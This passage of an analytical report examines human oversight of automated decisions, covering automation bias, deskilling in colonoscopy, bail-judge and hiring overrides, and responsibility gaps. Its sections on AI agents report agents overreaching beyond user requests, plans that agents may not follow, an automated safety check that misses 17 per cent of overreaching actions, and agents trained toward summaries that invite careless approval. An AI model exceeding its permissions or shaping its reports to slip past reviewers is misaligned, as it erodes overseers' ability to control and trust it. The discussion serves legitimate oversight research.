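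Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI's decline from other effects of time. It also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. A real malfunction might be subtler than this one, and doctors in a busy clinic would have less time to notice it.

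### Does using AI erode skill?

Colonoscopy offers a recent test of Bainbridge's claim about skill. During the examination, AI can mark possible polyps (bowel growths that may become cancerous) on the doctor's screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

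Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
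| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to AI help, then recover once they stop using it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to oversight, because reviewers have to catch errors while still using the machine.

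The Norwegian study also can't rule out a modest loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and beginners normally improve with time, which could hide a decline. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents get less practice at the underlying work, lose track of what the agent is doing and become worse at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries train the agents to produce more of them, which makes careless approval even easier.

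Much of the evidence in this position paper concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise it for months. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user has to follow a multi-step plan as it unfolds. This difference makes the user's task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

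### Reminders, colleagues and accountability

Some of the simplest remedies for inattention have done little. In a second cockpit experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found that having a partner reduced neither kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions and telling people in training that they must check also made no difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A warning about automation bias can help people question the aid's instructions, but it doesn't tell them where to look when the aid gives none.

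In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they expected but that had not been there, so an agency should be cautious about relying on an officer's memory of what they checked.

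### Judging before seeing the output

Another way to reduce overreliance on AI, according to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. The heart-sound trial tested one version of this, in which half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In the last block they got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, chance may explain part of the gap, but there was no sign that judging first helped.

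First judgements could still help someone else detect the problem. Suppose a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time unaided and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The two will disagree on 30 per cent of recordings when the AI is 90 per cent accurate, and on 75 per cent when it is always wrong. A hospital that logged both answers could spot the increase even if none of its doctors did. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions at scale. They add that a required first judgement may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time.

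### Planted errors

Employers can pay reviewers for catching planted errors, and can also use those errors to see when attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The Anthropic study shows that planted errors can reveal poor attention, but it did not test whether planting them repeatedly improves attention.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An agency can plant errors without making its software worse, but officers who can't tell planted errors from real ones will still see more errors. Planting errors is meant to make officers somewhat more suspicious, but too much suspicion would lead them to override correct flags as well.

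Planted errors are also a slow way to assess one person. If an agency plants errors in 5 per cent of an officer's 200 files, the officer faces ten tests. An officer who catches half of all errors on average will catch between three and seven of the ten about 89 per cent of the time, so ranking individual officers by their results would be unfair. Fifty such officers face 500 tests between them, enough to estimate the office's overall catch rate to within about five percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data in performance evaluations.

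### Fewer and larger review points

The evidence is mixed on whether asking people less often helps, as it should if they tire of constant requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked about every action. For another, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

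| Arrangement | Average requests | Overreaching requests approved | Overreaching actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who saw fewer requests were no more careful with them. Those who set rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups.

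Some of these approvals probably weren't mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might well welcome. Approvals to read private messages are harder to explain. They came from 35 per cent of those who approved every action and 74 per cent of the rule-setters who received that request. The scenario used no real accounts, so participants may have been more relaxed about privacy than they would be at home.

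Reviewing a plan gives the person more context than reviewing a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, the least informative format. But an agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. Reviewing a finished batch of work avoids this problem, but comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

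Running an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do, can eliminate some requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut the number of Claude Code's requests by 84 per cent. A sandbox only works if someone has set its boundaries correctly, so it moves part of the review to an earlier stage.

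### A second automated check

The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did far better than the testers, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. A more cautious first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6 per cent of the real cases but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions.

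In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they should be better than the check at judging whether they consented. The study with planted commands didn't test this, because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

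A check's effect also depends on what happens after it finds a problem. In Yan's study, the model referred every overreaching action to the user, but people approved nearly half of them. Anthropic's check blocks the action instead, and the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Blocking gives more control to whoever writes the check's rules. Anthropic lets users add their own rules, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they may have little or no control over.

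Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the check blocked as dangerous, possibly after hours without looking at its work. A short record of what the agent tried and why the check blocked it would at least give the user a starting point for that judgment.

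## Whether overrides make decisions better

### The break-even rule

In the earlier comparison of two reviewers, where the machine was wrong in 3 per cent of cases, the catch rate had to be more than about 32 times the false override rate for overriding to help. For a machine that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the figure is 99. Both figures assume that the two kinds of error are equally bad. More generally, let *p*, *c* and *f* stand, as before, for the machine's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate. If a machine error costs *M* and an error introduced by the reviewer costs *R*, overriding helps when

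*pcM* > (1 − *p*)*fR*

The required ratio can change a good deal if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose an officer reviews only stopped payments, 3 per cent of the stops are wrong, and the agency thinks stopping an honest claim is four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. The catch rate then needs to be only about 8 times the false override rate.

If wrong overrides do as much harm as the mistakes that right ones correct, overriding helps when more than half of the overrides are right. If the corrected mistakes are four times as harmful, more than a fifth is enough. An agency can therefore find out whether its officers' overrides help by rechecking only the cases they overrode.

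Laboratory and field studies have often found that people do little to improve automated decisions. In a 2021 review, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that compared people, an algorithm, and people assisted by the algorithm on the same decision task. The assisted people did best in only 16. This count doesn't distinguish bad overrides from machine errors that people let through, so it doesn't show whether overrides improve decisions.

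### Sixty-two bail judges

Checking whether an override was right requires knowing the correct decision, but the decision actually made can prevent anyone from finding that out. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem for bail judges in a large American city.

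The working-paper version covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, both of which the study counts as misconduct, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky, or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. Angelova and colleagues isolated the first reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

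Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for different scores to get a benchmark for every judge.

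Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although the 69 per cent figure has a standard error of 14 points. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

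The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The study estimates that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if they had released everybody. These figures imply that about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them less risky on average than the people the judges released. The 9 per cent is a rough estimate, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 per cent figure would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate among released people but raised total misconduct from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants.

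### A good ranking with a harsh cut-off

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw advice from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommended either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or release on a signature.

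The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its advice, but decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again. Llama 3, a language model the researchers tried in the tool's place, would also have imposed cash bail on more of these people than the judge did.

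The trial dealt with the missing evidence differently, by using random assignment. The two groups of defendants should therefore contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, the judge must have imposed needless bail on fewer of them there, even though nobody can identify them individually.

The two bail studies' results need not match, because they used different tools in different places and tested different things. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's leniency, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a tool's advice at its own cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. Overrides that make up for a bad cut-off can therefore help even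 when the reviewer is a poor judge of who is risky, though moving the cut-off would be simpler.

The comparison also depends on how bad needless cash bail is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better than the tool if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, they could not tell which was better, and the tool was not clearly better under any weighting they tried.

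### Information the machine lacks

To see what good judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. The rest included more than the top 10 per cent, but still beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points on average. The two groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience and political party made no measurable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

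The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, which predicted more. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges also attached drug and alcohol conditions to release more often, by 9.3 percentage points. Some of their advantage may therefore come from lowering defendants' risk through treatment rather than from predicting it more accurately.

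Retail allows a cleaner test of private information, because a company can ignore its managers' overrides in some stores. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a car parts seller whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company's buyers rejected more than half of the flags. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others.

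The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall but increased it by more than 23 per cent for new products. New products have no sales history for the software to learn from, but buyers hear from suppliers which parts dealers are ordering. The overall result was negative because most of the products were not new.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information than their software when a technical fault fed wrong data into some of its risk scores. The staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use the scores, which range from 1 to 20, to help choose which calls to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been.

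When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right to investigate the underscored cases more often, since more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. The software marked the riskiest cases for "mandatory" investigation, which staff could waive only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label and 57 per cent of those that should not have had it.

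De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call, could open the original records and had learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers could not test this, and staff who have only worked with the score might do worse. The fault was also unusually visible because the correct family history was still in the database. Staff would not have had that clue if the model had weighed correct data badly.

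People with no extra information can add little to an automated decision. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Sele and Chugunova, describes their experiment in which 292 university students predicted other people's maths results from short profiles, with advice from a statistical model or from other people. Students who could adjust the advice made it less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust it when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust badly wrong advice, they changed it by less.

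It is hard for an observer to tell whether people who have private information are also using it well. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flags students at risk of dropping out. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and logged what they did in each, such as suggesting a change of timetable. The researchers checked whether these actions were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm couldn't explain. They estimate that two in three actions plausibly drew on information outside that data. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

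Passing this check is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, because an adviser might notice that a student is struggling and still give useless advice. Students in the programme graduated more often than a randomly chosen comparison group, but that result reflects the combined effect of the software, the extra meetings and the advisers. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions that tried the programme to have significant gains. The study also lacked the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so it measures their discretion in general rather than their overrides.

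### Feedback and incentives

People who hire staff can find out how their choices turn out, but they may have little reason to care. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

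Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate, about 10 percentage points, was associated with recruits staying 6 to 7 per cent less time in the job. Turnover matters to these firms because half of their recruits left within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

Exceptions were not randomly assigned to these managers, and the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The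 evidence is therefore stronger against hiring reds than against exceptions in general.

The recruiters probably didn't manage the people they hired, so someone else had to deal with a bad choice. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving recruiters more feedback on their hires or tying their pay more closely to the results. Tying pay to results could also discourage good overrides if recruiters come to fear being wrong after overriding a recommendation, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

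Feedback can mislead when it comes from only one kind of mistake. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime but never about a detained one who would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Regular figures on all of a judge's past decisions would probably be more useful than the cases that happen to come back to court.

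### Choosing where to allow overrides

The bail study had an average of about 600 cases per judge, but its estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how good any one judge was. A court would therefore find it hard to identify any judges who beat the algorithm and let only them override it. A benefits office with fewer cases per officer would find this even harder.

Selecting by type of case is easier. Suppose an officer catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs. The machine gets about 3 per cent of ordinary claims wrong, but about 30 per cent of claims from people who have just become self-employed.

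| Per 1,000 claims | Ordinary | Newly self-employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine errors | 30 | 300 |
| Errors the officer corrects | 15 | 150 |
| Errors the officer introduces | 48.5 | 35 |
| Errors left | 63.5 | 185 |

With the same skill, the same officer doubles the errors in the first group but reduces those in the second by more than a third. At the car-parts company, new products were comparable to the second group. But to allow overrides only in cases like these, the agency has to know where its machine is weak, and it would be slow to discover new weaknesses elsewhere.

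People can also contribute what they know before the algorithm runs. In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the sales forecasts that went into a stock-planning algorithm. Profit was on average 4.92 per cent higher than under full automation. The data cover 24 merchants and 17,476 products. The researchers class only 521 of the products as being in their growth stage, so new products are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

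The two retail experiments tested different decisions, so they don't prove that changing an input is always better than overriding an output. Changing the input may be better because a merchant who has heard that a part will sell well can say so without working out how many each shop should stock. Similarly, a benefits officer could correct the record of a loan and have the software score the claim again.

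### Mercy, context and other values

Judging overrides by their accuracy assumes that everyone agrees on what the decision is for. Suppose 100 claimants each have a 60 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and each is a week from eviction. The software recommends stopping all the payments, and the officer releases them all. An audit will count about 40 good overrides and 60 bad ones. But if stopping an honest claimant's payment at that moment is four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the officer has prevented 160 units of harm and caused 60. The officer may agree with the software's prediction and still be right to override its recommendation.

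The child-welfare figures raise the same difficulty. Staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases that the software had marked as mandatory, and most of those labels may have been correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff have to consider risk alongside what the caller said, recent investigations and the resources available. Declining to investigate a high-risk family that another worker visited last week is not necessarily an error.

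This objection could excuse almost any bad override, since a reviewer can always claim to have been pursuing some other aim. But researchers can often test the claim. If the weaker bail judges cared mainly about preventing serious crime, they should do better when serious crimes count for more. Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and an estimated 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because the more accurate judges tended to be fairer as well. Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers who made many exceptions were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner, and found no sign of it.

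Bail decisions are unusually easy to test this way because the law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Comparing judges at equal release rates avoids penalising those who are lenient towards everybody, but it still lowers the score of a judge who releases a high-risk defendant because he has children at home. Releasing him for that reason may be humane, but the law doesn't allow it. Sentencing judges and university admissions staff may pursue several aims at once, so a low accuracy score is much weaker evidence against them.

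Some overrides are acts of mercy that don't depend on predicted outcomes. An officer may let a first mistake go because people deserve a second chance, and data on later fraud can't show whether that was right. The agency can still check whether its rules allow this, whether the officer recorded the reason at the time, and whether other claimants in the same position got the same treatment. An officer who forgives only the claimants they like fails the last check, even if each release seems kind on its own. If many officers release the same sort of claim for the same good reason, the agency should change the rule for all such claims, so that a second chance doesn't depend on which officer handles the claim.

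## Whether automation leaves nobody responsible

Even a careful reviewer misses some errors. Suppose the fraud software flags an honest claimant. The officer reads the file properly, finds no reason to doubt the flag and stops the payment. The developer had tested the model and told the agency how often it is wrong. The claimant falls behind on the rent and loses their home. Everyone seems to have done their job, so it is hard to say who should answer for the result. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, where someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

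### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee the result.
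2. When a learning machine causes a harm, nobody had enough of either.
3. The harm still calls for someone to answer for it.

If all three are true, society must either give up such machines or accept harms that nobody answers for. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic, while Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

Matthias bases the link between control and responsibility on how people treat ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

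No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors. Human supervision may not help, because the machine may have more information than the supervisor or act too fast. Supervision can also defeat the purpose of a machine, such as software that detects lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist.

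Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers warned the army that the aircraft might choose wrong targets, and the commander who sent it did not choose this one. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. An army could decide to hold the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair. (Madeleine Elish later coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who absorbs blame in this way.)

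Sparrow also argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. Giving a human the final decision doesn't remove the difficulty. If a fighter pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because an AI display marked it as an enemy, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. A benefits officer who relies on an automated flag is in much the same position.

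### Objections

Responsibility may not require control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this example to show how responsibility can come from an earlier choice. The driver doesn't need to foresee which pedestrian they will hit to be responsible. Likewise, an agency that knows its software is wrong in 3 per cent of the cases where it stops a payment can foresee 30 errors in every 1,000 stopped payments, even if it can't foresee whom they will affect.

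Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But a person can be responsible for taking a risk even when the outcome isn't guaranteed. A better reply is that driving drunk is wrong whether or not anyone gets hurt, whereas introducing well-tested software may be reasonable. So tracing the harm back to the agency's choice lets the claimant question whoever made it, though that person may not be to blame.

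People might also accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that the holder of a prestigious office agree to answer for what a machine does, as a condition of holding the office. That seems fair for the well-paid head of a benefits service who can refuse the job or delay the software, but much less fair for an officer who learns of the arrangement when the software arrives.

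People may have more control over learning machines than Matthias assumes. His case is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. If a model stays fixed between updates, the developer can test the same version that the officers use. Somebody also chooses where to use the machine, how many cases it handles and when to switch it off. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A clear hierarchy helps to identify who made each choice, but it doesn't show that any of these people had enough control to deserve blame for a particular killing.

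Some harms may not require anyone to take the blame. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) recounts a similar point that Simpson and Müller made about bridges in 2016. People accept that a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for robots if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

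Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may believe they did all that anyone could expect, while the people they harmed have good reason to disagree. This is a reason to involve the public in setting the standard, but it doesn't refute Simpson and Müller's main point.

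"Responsible" also has two senses in this argument. Matthias says a responsible person either should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs or rightly attracts reactions such as resentment and praise. Control and foresight are plausible conditions for resentment, but much less plausible conditions for owing an explanation, since people often have to explain accidents they could not have prevented. An explanation is part of what Sparrow's grieving relatives are owed. So even if nobody deserves blame for the wrongly stopped payment, somebody may still have to explain it.

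### Many hands and other older barriers

Long before machine learning, organisations found it hard to identify who was responsible for a decision. One reason, according to Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), is that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible for the outcome.

Suppose a bank sends the agency a faulty record, a data team copies it without checking, an analyst sets a low threshold, a manager allows two minutes for each file and the officer signs. Any of the five could have prevented the wrong stop, and each can blame the other four. Matthias's lift is different because, on his account, nobody could have prevented the delay. An investigation can help a great deal with a problem of many hands by finding out who did what, but in a true responsibility gap it would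 find that everyone involved had a good excuse. Thompson thought officials could still be personally responsible for their contributions, so the involvement of others is a poor excuse by itself.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) lists the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The second is the belief that software always has bugs, which makes each failure look like bad luck. The third is blaming the computer, as when an officer tells a claimant that "the system" stopped the payment. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for the harm they cause.

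Ordinary software with a typing error in its code could cause all four of these barriers, even if it doesn't learn. Nissenbaum's point about bugs also applies to Matthias, who treats errors as an unavoidable feature of learning machines. Even if some errors are unavoidable, a particular error may not be, and someone has to check before excusing it as unavoidable. Many apparent responsibility gaps in a benefits agency would probably turn out to be cases of many hands or poor records.

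### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps, which have different causes and can also arise without machine learning. This report adds the examples from the benefits office.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew and controlled | Everyone involved in a wrong stop has a valid excuse |
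| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to one another | The officer can't tell the claimant what lay behind the flag |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain a decision to a public forum | A contractor won't tell the minister how the model works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The analyst improves accuracy but never asks what happens to people wrongly flagged |

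"Moral accountability" is looser than accountability in Bovens's sense, because it covers the everyday expectation that people explain themselves. Active responsibility is the only one of the four that concerns future conduct. It can fail because people don't recognise a duty or can't carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the law limits how they may use a new weapon, but lack the training to use it properly or to resist pressure from their superiors.

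A remedy for one gap may do little for another. An explainable model would help the officer talk to the claimant, but there might still be nobody to blame for a failure, because a failure that experts can explain afterwards may have been impossible to predict. Blame also doesn't always require an explainable model. A commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for that decision if the weapon kills civilians. Compensation without proof of fault can pay the claimant's rent arrears, but it doesn't explain what went wrong, and a rich company may treat it as just another cost.

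Active responsibility is probably the best place to start, because it affects the other kinds. If a manager has a clear duty to measure wrong stops before the software goes live, and the time to do it, "nobody could have known" no longer excuses a failure to look. The manager will also have something to tell the claimant and parliament.

### Reasons to worry less

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no such gap, because holding others responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms and can adapt to include machines. This is a convincing reply to anyone who equates responsibility with blame, but it is less convincing about the machines themselves. Retraining the fraud software may correct its behaviour, much as criticism corrects a person's, but it doesn't give the claimant an explanation or a sincere apology.

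In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when a gap occurs and to show why it would matter. He finds it unclear which situations produce gaps, and he rejects the two main worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war. Whether gaps have bad consequences depends on what else an organisation does. An agency can compensate claimants, correct its software and discipline careless staff even if one particular error was nobody's fault. If it does none of these things, having nobody to blame removes one of the few remaining incentives to be careful.

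John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and whoever makes them may feel guilty for years. If an officer has one emergency grant left and two families are about to lose their homes, letting a machine choose could spare the officer that guilt.

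Someone still has to decide how the machine ranks the families, although that may be easier when done calmly and in advance. Danaher's argument also applies only to tragic choices, not to mistakes such as stopping an honest claimant's payment because of a faulty bank record. An agency that described such mistakes as tragic choices would be using the argument to avoid questions it could answer.

### Meaningful human control

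Another approach is to design systems that make responsibility gaps less likely. *Meaningful human control* began as a principle for autonomous weapons, that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. They adapted these from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

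A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. To show how a system can fail this condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

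The fraud software may have a similar weakness. If it flags a loan from a sister as readily as undeclared earnings, it is responding to the deposit, but the agency's reason for stopping payments is fraud. However, the "system" here includes the people and procedures around the software, so an officer who discovers the loan and releases the payment makes the system as a whole respond to fraud. An overloaded officer can do this for only a few files.

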